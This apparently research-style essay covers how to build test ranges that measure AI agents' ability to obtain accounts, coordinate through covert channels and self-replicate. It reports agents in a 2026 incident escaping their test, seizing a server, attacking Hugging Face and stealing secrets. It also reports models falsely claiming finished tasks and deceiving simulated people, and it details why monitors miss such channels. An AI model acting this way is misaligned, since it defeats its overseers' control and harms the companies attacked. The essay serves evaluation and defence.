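| Command & Control | Persistence | Build a command system across several machines to a fixed specification |

Everything runs in a sandbox. Where possible, AISI replaced outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors with simulations, so agents can practise buying a server without spending money or deceiving a real company. The simulated AWS sign-up includes the email and phone barriers, and the know-your-customer (KYC) family tests a third barrier separately.

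The Command & Control family comes closest to the coordination that OpenAI's agents showed in 2026. But the agent works from a specification of what to build, so the task measures engineering skill and gives little evidence of which services an agent would choose for itself.

AISI tested seven leading models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that usually fails can still score high. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded only 6.7% of the time would reach 50%, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5.

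Models did well at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. None passed the know-your-customer (KYC) check, and many drew crude identity cards with basic graphics software. AISI concluded that agents would have trouble using ordinary financial services without a person's help. It also expected scores to rise substantially, because companies had released better image generators since the test.

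Some failures had little to do with ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue. A simulated sign-up page may therefore cause failures that the real page wouldn't. It may also let agents succeed where they would fail on the real page, because an agent that recognises a simulation has less reason to avoid deception.

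AISI designed RepliBench mainly to support claims that a model can't replicate itself. A model that fails a necessary component probably can't replicate, but passing every component doesn't show that it can, because the benchmark never runs the tasks as one sequence.

### Scores since RepliBench

On 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running.

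The models behind those scores are now more than a year old. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not yet use many such abilities together over long periods in the real world. The July incident has made that judgement out of date for intrusion and coordination. It provides much less evidence about accounts, because the agents' attempts to register on Hugging Face apparently failed.

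There is some evidence that newer agents can get accounts on other real services. In AISI's July 2026 tests, for example, an agent used several false identities on GitHub. A tester would also need the number of failed sign-ups to calculate a success rate.

Agents can also spread without creating an account. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that openly available models could already break into simple targets and copy themselves onto them, and that leading models did so more often.

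Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two relevant studies they assessed had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies in their review had high external validity. Their evidence covers models released up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about current ones. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, criticizes earlier experiments for under-representing limits on computing power and on the money to pay for it, which are the limits a payment check enforces.

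Uuk and colleagues also doubt that responsible researchers can ever test the most dangerous abilities with high external validity. Sign-up is a mild example of the problem. To measure how often an agent can open an account under a false identity on a real platform, a tester would have to let the agent deceive the platform or get the platform's permission first.

### How often agents solve CAPTCHAs

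CAPTCHAs are easier to study because researchers can build their own. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), people solved 93.3% of the puzzles on average, and every AI agent tested did far worse. A year later, Song and colleagues tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. On a clean page, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%.

They then made the test more realistic by adding distracting material to the page, making some of the puzzles harder, and, for eight of the ten types, checking how the agent had moved and clicked as well as its answer.

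| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Eight types, answer only | Same eight types, actions checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Checking the agent's actions cut Claude Opus 4.6's success by almost three quarters and moved it from first place to third. A test range with a mock CAPTCHA that checks only the answer could therefore greatly overstate how often an agent would get through. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even the stricter version leaves out much of what a real service uses to detect bots.

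Scores also depend on the puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of the set used in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), compared with 70.0% on Song and colleagues' clean pages. A smaller model trained specifically for CAPTCHAs solved 84.2%. A general-purpose agent's score may therefore understate what an agent could do with a specialised tool.

All of these models date from early 2026 or before, and their successors probably do better, so an old score would tend to make the barrier look stronger than it is. A tester who wants a current figure has to repeat the measurement with the model being tested.

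### What a phone code costs

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to verify fake accounts by text message on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

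The average global price of a verification also varied by platform, from $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X and Instagram to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At these prices, requiring a phone code does little to stop anyone with money, though it might stop an agent without any.

Paying doesn't guarantee an account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. A test-range designer could set the pass rate of a mocked phone check at either figure and cite the same study for it. Running the test at both rates and reporting how much the result changes would be more informative.

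The prices come from a market for human customers, and the index does not measure how often AI agents use it. Laws may also have changed the market. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in much of this trade, but the study ended too soon to measure the effect.

### Identity rules for cloud customers

Rented computers are among the most useful things an agent could get with an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to check their customers' identities and meet monitoring and reporting requirements. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and the Biden administration's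 executive order on AI.

The rule would apply to foreign customers. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* that each provider would need a "Customer Identification Program". Providers would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document. A range that demands an identity document from every cloud customer would be stricter than the rule, even if the rule came into force. Companies can still choose to ask for documents, so a designer who wants a realistic check has to copy a particular provider's practice.

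### Sign-up and payment systems built for agents

Some companies now want agents to open accounts. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting and domain names, announced that agents could create an account, start a paid subscription and register a domain for a user. The system, developed with the payment company Stripe, has three parts:

- The agent looks up the available services in a catalogue.
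- Stripe vouches for the identity of the user, who has already signed in, and Cloudflare opens an account if the user has none.
- Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider.

A person still has to have a Stripe account, add a payment method and accept Cloudflare's terms, so the identity check still exists but happens earlier. An agent working for a signed-in user meets almost no barrier, but an agent acting without a user still has to get a Stripe account.

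Cloudflare later removed sign-up for short-lived projects. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) describes accounts that an agent can use immediately to put a website or program online, and that Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes unless a person claims them. It also mentions auth.md, a scheme from the company WorkOS that lets agents open accounts through existing login standards.

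Several agents can use the same temporary project during its one-hour lifetime, but it expires much too soon for them to leave anything there for later runs to find. The main limit is therefore the short lifetime rather than an identity check. A range designer who copied Cloudflare's ordinary sign-up page but left out temporary projects would make the service look harder to use than it is.

Because of these systems, asking whether agents can open accounts is also less useful without some detail about the agent. A coding agent whose owner has given it a budget may already have an account, a domain and a server. OpenAI's agents in July had none of these, and no user wanted them to have any.

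### Four checks and ten attempts

An invented example shows how separate checks combine. Suppose a service asks for an email address, a CAPTCHA, a phone code and a payment card, and an agent that reaches each check passes it with probability 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of passing all four in one attempt is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.081.

An attempt then works about once in 12. If ten copies of the agent each try once, and their attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

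1 − (1 − 0.081)¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

At least one of the ten copies will therefore probably get an account, although any single copy will probably fail. Removing or supplying some of the checks changes both probabilities.

| Checks in the test | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.1% | 57% |
| Payment card supplied | 27% | 96% |
| Card and phone code supplied | 54% | More than 99.9% |
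| Account supplied | 100% | 100% |
| All four, plus an identity check that no agent passes | 0% | 0% |

If the tester handed out a single debit card, an uncertain result would become nearly certain. The result also depends on how the designer mocks the CAPTCHA. With the other three checks unchanged, if the mock checks only the answer and the agent solves 88%, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the chance of at least one success in ten rises to 72%. If the mock also checks the agent's actions and the agent solves 23.8%, the chance falls to 28%.

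The identity check in the last row has the largest effect. RepliBench found that no model passed its KYC check. Taken literally, this result would give any chain containing such a check zero chance of success, however many copies tried. A later model that passed the check even occasionally would change that abruptly.

### Why the attempts aren't independent

Copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, and their real attempts affect one another. If one copy can't solve a certain puzzle, the next probably can't either. In the extreme case, all ten copies succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is 8.1%, the same as for one copy.

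The copies may also share a network address or a card. Anton Dek, who worked on the Cambridge index, says some platforms ban a network address after a failed registration. One copy's failed registration could then block the other nine. A company that rejects a stolen or empty card once is likely to reject it every time.

Other links between attempts can help the agents. If copies can tell each other what went wrong, later attempts may do better than earlier ones, and the chance of at least one success could rise above 57%. OpenAI's agents similarly shared working methods on their message board. A range that resets everything between attempts removes both the bans and the shared lessons, so its attempts may be closer to independent than those on the internet.

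The four pass rates may be linked too. Multiplying them is correct only if each one describes agents that have passed the earlier checks. A tester who measures each check in a separate experiment, as RepliBench does with its components, doesn't know whether the rates meet this condition. For example, an agent that takes too long over the CAPTCHA may find that its email link has expired. Something similar happened in the TaskRabbit test.

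### One account for many copies

Ten copies may not need ten accounts to coordinate. If one copy opens an account on a file host and gives the others the password, all ten can read and write there. In the read-write model, that one account connects all 90 ordered pairs. With a 57% chance of at least one copy opening an account, the expected number of connected pairs is about 51.

If every copy needs its own account on a service, the probability that two given copies both get one is 0.081², or about 0.66%. Among ten copies, the expected number of connected ordered pairs is therefore only 0.6. On a public site that anyone can read, only the sender needs an account. One copy with an account can send to the other nine, which makes nine ordered pairs, but they can't reply there without accounts of their own.

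For a shared account, the chance that at least one copy succeeds therefore matters more than the average success rate per copy, which most tests report. But copies can share the password only if they already have a working channel, or if the copy that has it passes it on to new copies it starts. OpenAI's agents had the package server as a channel. If ten copies are isolated and one has an account, the other nine can't use it.

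If agents share an account, the company can also cut them all off by closing it. Many logins from different machines may make the account easier to notice, so sharing could get it closed sooner.

Little published evidence exists on how quickly companies suspend agents' accounts. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July, a week after the main attack ended, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation, and Hugging Face had already done so. A company that had not noticed an intrusion would presumably have taken longer. Testers can't treat suspension as a minor detail only because it is slow, since a test that runs for a few hours would end before the suspension even of an account that is certain to close in a week.

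### Which way each omission biases a result

Leaving out a whole service removes possible channels, whereas leaving out only its sign-up checks lets agents into it too easily.

| What the test does | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Leaves out services that need an account | Understates the channels open to agents |
| Supplies a mailbox | Overstates how easily agents get accounts |
| Omits the CAPTCHA, or checks only the answer | Overstates it, perhaps by a large factor |
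| Shows the agent a phone code | Overstates it, more for agents without money |
| Supplies a payment card | Overstates it, except for agents whose users give them a budget |
| Omits the identity document | Overstates access to financial services, with little effect where the real service doesn't ask |
| Omits rate limits and bans | Overstates success over repeated attempts |
| Never suspends accounts | Overstates how long a channel lasts |
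| Requires full sign-up everywhere | Understates access, since some services need none |
| Contains no exposed credentials | Understates access |

Requiring human approval for every step can bias a test. The agent looks less capable if the person blocks a harmful action, and more capable if the person gives it a hint. Delays can also affect the result, as happened in 2023 when a CAPTCHA expired.

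A tester can measure part of the bias by running the same agents twice, once with an account supplied and once with the checks in place. If the agents coordinate in the first run but not in the second, the checks probably stopped them, and the result depends on how closely the mocked checks match real ones. If the agents fail to coordinate in both runs, a more realistic sign-up page would not have changed the finding.

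## Background traffic and how easily covert channels are detected

A company can close an agent's account or delete its messages only after someone notices them. Noticing them is fairly easy on a range with no users, because almost any unexpected connection comes from the agents under test. On a company's network, the same connection is mixed in with benign background traffic, the ordinary activity of staff and software. Security staff commonly use "covert channel" loosely to mean a command channel that passes for part of that activity.

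### Precision and the base rate

A detector is a program that flags suspicious connections on a network. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of covert connections it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign connections it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of all connections that are covert. Precision is the share of flagged connections that are covert.

Out of N connections, pN are covert, and the detector flags TPR × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are benign, and it flags FPR × (1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels N:

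precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

The table uses a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The network always has 20 covert connections, and only the amount of other traffic changes.

| Total connections | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| 20,000 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 200,000 | 19 | 200 | 9% |
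| 1,000,000 | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |

A defender on the smallest network has 21 alarms to check, and 19 are real. On the largest network, the same detector produces more than 1,000 alarms, nearly all of them false.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the target is. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this rarity makes the false-positive rate the limiting factor. In the last row of the table, catching all 20 covert connections would barely change the precision. Restoring it to 91% would take a false-positive rate of about 0.0002%, or one false alarm in 500,000 benign connections. Axelsson's example has the same base rate, with 20 intrusion records among a million, from two intrusions a day that leave ten records each. Even if a detector caught all 20 records and had a false-positive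 rate of 0.001%, only about two thirds of its alarms would be correct.

The security company Elisity says its own systems produce more than 2.1 billion log events a week, which its filters reduce to about 4,000 alerts. An FPR of 0.1% would produce about 2.1 million. Elisity's filters marked 200 alerts a week as critical, and a senior analyst needed 30 minutes for each. At that pace, the alarms in the table's last row would take more than 500 hours to check. However, a log event isn't a connection, and a low number of alerts doesn't show how many intrusions the filters miss.

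### What a test with no false alarms shows

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. A small range may not produce any false positives to analyse. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms among the 1,980 benign connections in the table's first row. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that never happens in n independent trials has a true rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The limit here is 3/1,980, or 0.15%, which still allows about 1,500 false alarms per million benign connections.

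To show that at least half of the alarms on the largest network would be correct, the tester would need evidence that the false positive rate (FPR) is below 0.0019%. That takes about 158,000 benign connections without a false alarm. The connections must also be independent, so running one script 158,000 times wouldn't count.

A tester can measure the FPR by running the background traffic with the agents switched off, since every alarm is then false. The tester can then use the formula to report precision for several base rates instead of only the range's own.

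### Variety, change and legitimate automation

Adding a million connections to a range fixes only the base rate. If 40 scripts generate the traffic and one of them causes all 1,000 false alarms, the defender can remove them all with a single exception. On a real network, false alarms have many causes, and new causes appear whenever staff change their habits or install new software.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) made a broader version of this argument in *Outside the Closed World*, a paper on machine learning for intrusion detection. In a closed world, the examples used to build a detector cover everything it will later have to classify. Sommer and Paxson point out that traffic varies greatly even within one network, so unusual activity is often harmless. They also say that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning, because an analyst has to investigate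 each false alarm, while recommending the wrong book does an online shop little harm.

Some legitimate software also behaves much like a command channel. Backup programs and update services contact outside servers at regular intervals, and build servers repeatedly download packages. Elastic, which sells security software, advises customers to adjust noisy rules to suit the machine's role and the program that started the activity. It treats connections to well-known AI model services as baseline traffic rather than evidence of a command channel.

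Elastic also lists signs that an AI agent is behind an intrusion, such as repeating an action that has already worked or following a skilled step with a malformed command. A legitimate coding agent could do both. On a range where the agents under test are the only AI agents, a defender can treat anything that looks like an agent as hostile. That rule would cause false alarms at a company whose programmers use coding agents every day.

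Defenders can improve precision by combining alarms from the same machine. Suppose 1,000 machines make 1,000 connections each, and all 20 covert connections come from one machine. With the same detector, a typical machine sets off about one false alarm, while the compromised one sets off about 20. If false alarms were independent, an innocent machine would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching ten alarms, so a threshold of ten would almost always pick out the right machine. But a backup program that causes a false alarm one night will probably cause another the next, so some innocent machines would reach ten too.

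### Detectors moved to another network

The formula also assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same when the detector moves, but evidence from intrusion detection suggests they often don't.

A well-known example is the test data that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced in 1999 for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and added attacks. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. It found artefacts, accidental features of the simulation that revealed attacks. For example, each packet carries a counter that falls by one at every router, and two values of this counter appeared only in attack traffic. A detector could score well by learning those two values.

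Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation and tested five detectors again. The detectors found fewer attacks, but the reasons for their detections were more plausible. A range for AI agents could have similar artefacts if, for instance, all the agents' connections start from one attack machine that no simulated employee uses. A designer can check for this by running a harmless program on that machine. If the detector still raises an alarm, it is reacting to the machine rather than the agents' channel.

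More recent studies have trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, did this with four types of detector and four datasets. The detectors were nearly perfect on the dataset they were trained on. On the others, they did about as well as chance, except for a few combinations of attack and dataset. Two of the four datasets are corrected versions of the other two, so the study covers less variety than it would with four unrelated datasets.

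In *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Layeghy and Portmann (2022) similarly found that none of the seven models they tested worked well across all four datasets. Models that learned without labelled attacks generally transferred better than those that learned from labelled examples.

For a detector that does no better than chance, the TPR equals the FPR, and the formula reduces to precision = p. Only 1% of such a detector's alarms would be correct, even on the smallest network in the table. The two recent studies used artificial datasets with many kinds of attack, so they don't give an error rate for channels between AI agents, but they show that a near-perfect score on one test network is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

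### How ranges generate traffic

The oldest approach is to record traffic on a real network and replay it on the range. This preserves the traffic volume and mix of services from one place and time, but the replayed traffic can't change in response to events on the range. If a defender blocks a file host, the replay still shows employees using it. Recordings also go out of date, and their owners may have to remove private content before sharing them.

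Scripts can respond in simple ways, and a designer can run as many as the hardware allows. But they tend to repeat the same actions, and they lack the mistakes and odd habits that cause many false alarms on a real network.

*GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes GHOSTS, a more detailed system developed by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It runs on the range's own computers and simulates their users. Each simulated user follows a timeline, browsing websites, writing documents and sending email with the same programs an employee would use. The activity therefore leaves files and logs on the machine as well as traffic on the network. But designers still have to decide what the users do, and the users have no real work that a blocked service would interrupt.

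Language models can make these choices instead. A simulated user that runs on one can write varied emails, answer a colleague or open a suspicious attachment. Such users could have opened the phishing emails in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' healthcare and government exercise. But many copies of one model may behave more alike than the staff of a real company. Their activity may also look like that of the agents under test, which would make detection harder. That difficulty is more realistic for a company with many AI agents than for one with none.

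| Method | What it reproduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | One real network's volume and mix of services | Any response to agents or defenders |
| Scripts | Chosen services at any volume | Variety, mistakes and gradual change |
| Simulated users such as GHOSTS | Ordinary programs in use, with files and logs | Behaviour that nobody planned |
| Language-model users | Varied text and reactions to events | The differences between real people |

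All four mainly imitate people inside the organisation, so a range needs another source, such as an emulated social media platform, to simulate strangers on outside services.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The July 2026 incident shows that people can miss a channel even where there is little background traffic, as in the part of Artifactory that held the main message board. Axios points out that OpenAI's staff had seen an earlier board several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes one sighting and three alerts.

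| Date | Signal | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team observed an agent | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | Alert about a scan of the research network | ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
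| 5 July | Alert after the server became unavailable | Signs that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related requests | A link to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The three alerts that led staff to the agents were responses to a network scan, a server failure and some odd requests, not to the messages themselves.

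The 27 June alert was correct, and the responders worked out what the agents were doing, but they then wrongly judged that the test could continue. Agents had gained administrator rights the evening before, and on 29 June they first ran their own programs on the server through its plugin system. The leaders of the 5 July response hadn't understood the board, although other staff had identified it eight days earlier. If a range is scored only on whether an alert appears, 27 June would count as a success.

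OpenAI's list of key events has no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The 19 July alert came from separate activity on OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours or so between that alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

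The base rate can't explain why OpenAI missed the channel, at least if a monitor judges whole agents instead of single connections. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board. If there were, say, 40,000 agents in all, then 3% of them used it, and a monitor with the true and false positive rates from the earlier example would have been correct for about 97% of the agents it flagged.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and gives no false-positive rate. The rate matters because staff should now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A company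 under attack from someone else's agents usually can't read the agents' reasoning.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security records detected the intrusion by combining several signals, rather than from one decisive alarm. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the system then underestimated the severity of the result and failed to alert the on-call staff, which delayed the response. noze says instead that nothing combined the signals during the attack. Hugging Face's account contradicts this, so the failure to alert staff more likely explains the delay.

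The agents first read files from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, almost 58 hours later, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents produced much of the noise themselves. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says their early probes looked like weak signals, each too minor to escalate. On a range with no other users, a defender could attribute all these failed attempts to the agents and use them to find the successful ones.

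The total also overstates what Hugging Face could see during the attack. Its investigators recovered many of the actions from logs on the Modal customer's sandbox, which they obtained while stopping the intrusion, according to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They then matched these logs with their own. noze reports that even with these records, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets they eventually identified, because the agents had encoded the rest. A tester also has hindsight and should score a range's defenders only on the records those defenders had at the time.

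### What real defenders have that ranges lack

A busy network makes a covert channel harder to find, but its defenders also have help from outside. Security companies collect threat intelligence, which is information about attackers' tools, servers and methods, and share or sell it. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes how the company's monitoring identified two of the agents' dead drops during the incident, although the company was neither running the agents nor under attack. A closed range has no such outside monitoring unless its designer adds it.

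The operators of outside services also keep records, and comparing records between companies can reveal links that one company alone would miss. The credentials OpenAI reported to Hugging Face on 20 July came from files in the storage account at Organization 1. Hugging Face had found the same account in its own investigation, along with the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, although each had seen only part of it.

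Real defenders can also look back over months of ordinary activity. In an article on its alert system, Elastic explains that the software checks how analysts judged alerts from the same rule over the previous 30 days. If 48 of a rule's 50 alerts were false, its record suggests a precision of 4%, and an analyst can treat the next alert accordingly. Past activity also shows which connections are new. On a freshly reset range every connection is new, so a detector that looks for new connections either flags everything or has to stay off.

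Lee recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so they produce few false alarms and give high precision even when attacks are rare. On a range without users, almost every machine works like a decoy, so a test there can't show how much real decoys would add.

A designer can supply some of this help by running simulated users for several weeks before the test and by giving defenders the outside services' logs and a list of known malicious addresses. Testing defenders with and without each of these three aids would show how much it helps, provided the background traffic stays the same.

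## Emulating messaging, social media and collaboration platforms

A range designer who wants agents to meet strangers, join group chats or post in public has to build platforms for them inside the closed network. A platform emulator is a working imitation of a messaging, social media or collaboration platform that runs inside a range. Emulators fit the usual definition of a range. The *Cyber Range Features Checklist* (2025) from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO) includes internet and third-party services in what a range simulates. Military trainers and the makers of agent benchmarks already run such emulators, mostly to train people or to test how well agents do office work.

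### Names, routes and certificates

To open a web page, a program looks up the site's numerical address on a name server. Routers carry the request to that address, and the site sends back a certificate that lets the program check whose site it is. A closed range needs its own name servers, routing and certificates, or most software will report an error before any page appears.

Carnegie Mellon University (2022) presents TopGen and GreyBox as tools for bringing internet services to networks with no outside connection. According to the documentation for *TopGen*, its name servers use the same IP addresses as Google's public ones, so a program that normally relies on Google's servers needs no new settings. TopGen also creates a certificate authority, which vouches for websites, and signs a certificate for each site it imitates. The designer installs the authority's own certificate on the range's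 machines so that browsers accept the site certificates. A single computer can stand in for many websites because it takes over all their addresses.

*GreyBox* simulates internet routes by running 69 backbone routers in containers on one computer. It delays traffic between the routers according to the distance between their real-world locations. Every request for a web page ends at the same TopGen container but passes through a plausible series of routers on the way.

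SEED, another internet emulator, creates containers from a Python program in which the designer lists the networks, routers and services. *The SEED Internet Emulator and Its Applications in Cybersecurity Education* (2022) describes a class exercise based on the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The exercise has 275 containers, including 240 vulnerable hosts. It took 86 lines of code to build and runs on a virtual machine with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. For comparison, the paper cites a 2018 estimate that a dedicated cyber range costs $336,000 to $576,000 in its first year.

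That comparison makes the emulator look better than it should, because its hosts run only small programs. A chat server or code host needs much more memory, and memory usually ran out first in the paper's tests. Traffic in the emulator also moves much faster than on the real internet. Still, SEED has ready-made blockchain and darknet services, so a designer could include storage that no single company can delete. The paper also proposes a component that imitates a domain registrar, which would let agents obtain new domain names during a test.

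### From copied pages to working platforms

TopGen copies websites by downloading them while the computer still has an internet connection. This takes about 15 minutes for Wikipedia's main site and can take several weeks for a long list of sites. Agents can read the copies but can't post to them, so R = 1 and W = 0 in the read-write model. TopGen also runs real mail servers, so two agents with mailboxes could email each other. However, an agent can't open a new mailbox, because the designer lists them all in advance.

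To add a platform where agents can post, the designer can use a TopGen setting that hands a domain name over to another server in the range. An agent that opens the address of a well-known chat service would then reach an open-source chat program the designer has installed there. The program has its own accounts, stored messages and a programming interface that lets other software read and post messages.

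### Social media simulators in military exercises

Armed forces have used simulated social media for about a decade. Defense One's *A New Social-Media Simulator Is Helping US Troops Train for Hybrid War* (2017) describes a program from the company Cubic that collected real tweets and remixed them for war games. NATO used a simpler simulation in its Trident Juncture exercises of 2015 and 2018.

*Guide to social media training with Somulator* (Bergh, 2023) describes a fuller system from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). Somulator combines five open-source programs: Mastodon in place of Twitter, Friendica for Facebook, Pixelfed for Instagram, PeerTube for YouTube, and Drupal for news sites. FFI chose existing software because copying even one commercial platform from scratch would have been expensive and people spread information differently on different platforms.

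Somulator has two types of account, which look the same to participants. Participants use one type and the organisers control the other. One organiser can post from many of these controlled accounts, by hand or on a schedule. After the exercise, the organisers can extract the data, delete the whole system and set it up again within minutes the next time. According to FFI's *Somulator* (2022), exercises have had between 20 and 4,000 participants, and NATO has used the system in its yearly Cyber Coalition exercise.

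These simulators train people to handle propaganda and false rumours, but a range for AI agents could use much of the same design. Organisers could use their accounts to play the strangers who read, answer or report an agent's posts. Somulator's social media programs use a common standard that lets separate servers exchange posts, so a designer could put two servers in unrelated parts of a range and test whether an agent's copies on one can reach its copies on the other.

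Some exercises already include something similar to agent coordination. *Simulating Online Behaviours and Threat Patterns for Training against Influence Operations* (Oliveri, Dey and Gadek, 2025) describes both campaigns that use coordinated accounts to spread false information and simulated networks for practising against them. In such an exercise, the organisers decide how the hostile accounts work together, whereas a coordination test would leave that to the agents.

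### Platforms in agent benchmarks

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of local websites on which agents carry out 812 everyday tasks. One is a forum that runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and holds 127,390 posts and 661,781 user accounts copied from Reddit itself. Another is a GitLab server with 300 code repositories. Agents also have a shop, a map, a copy of Wikipedia and a scratchpad for notes. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because CAPTCHAs and changing content would have made results hard to compare.

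*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) imitates a small software company. It has RocketChat for messages, GitLab for code and wiki pages, ownCloud for files, and Plane for managing projects. The agent can use RocketChat to message simulated colleagues, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. A language model writes their replies. Some tasks require the agent to ask a colleague for information that the task description leaves out.

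*TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds a set of agent tools on these four services, partly because they allow considerably more actions than other agent benchmarks. In a test of coordination, each extra action could also give agents another way to leave messages. Besides using chat, an agent could write in a project description, task comment or file name, much as OpenAI's agents wrote in folder names.

### Whether several agents can share one instance

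The software would let agents interact, since people use GitLab, forums and RocketChat in groups. Researchers run the benchmarks in a way that prevents agents from doing so.

WebArena has one prepared user account for each site that needs one, and logs every agent in to that account. If ten copies of an agent worked on the same forum server, they would all post as the same user. They would share writable state, and all 90 ordered pairs of copies could be connected, but no copy could tell from the account name which other copy wrote a post.

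After each agent finishes, the tester restores the site to its original state. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes software that automates this step and gives the example of an agent that changes a user's biography. The reset erases the change before the next agent starts. A biography would be a good place for one agent to leave a note for another, so the reset also removes a possible way for them to coordinate.

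A tester who wants isolated runs should reset the server after every task, including the ones that seem to be read-only. Zhou and colleagues point out that many of their tasks only involve looking up information, and that the site doesn't need restoring after those. But if an agent unexpectedly writes something during such a task, the next agent could find it.

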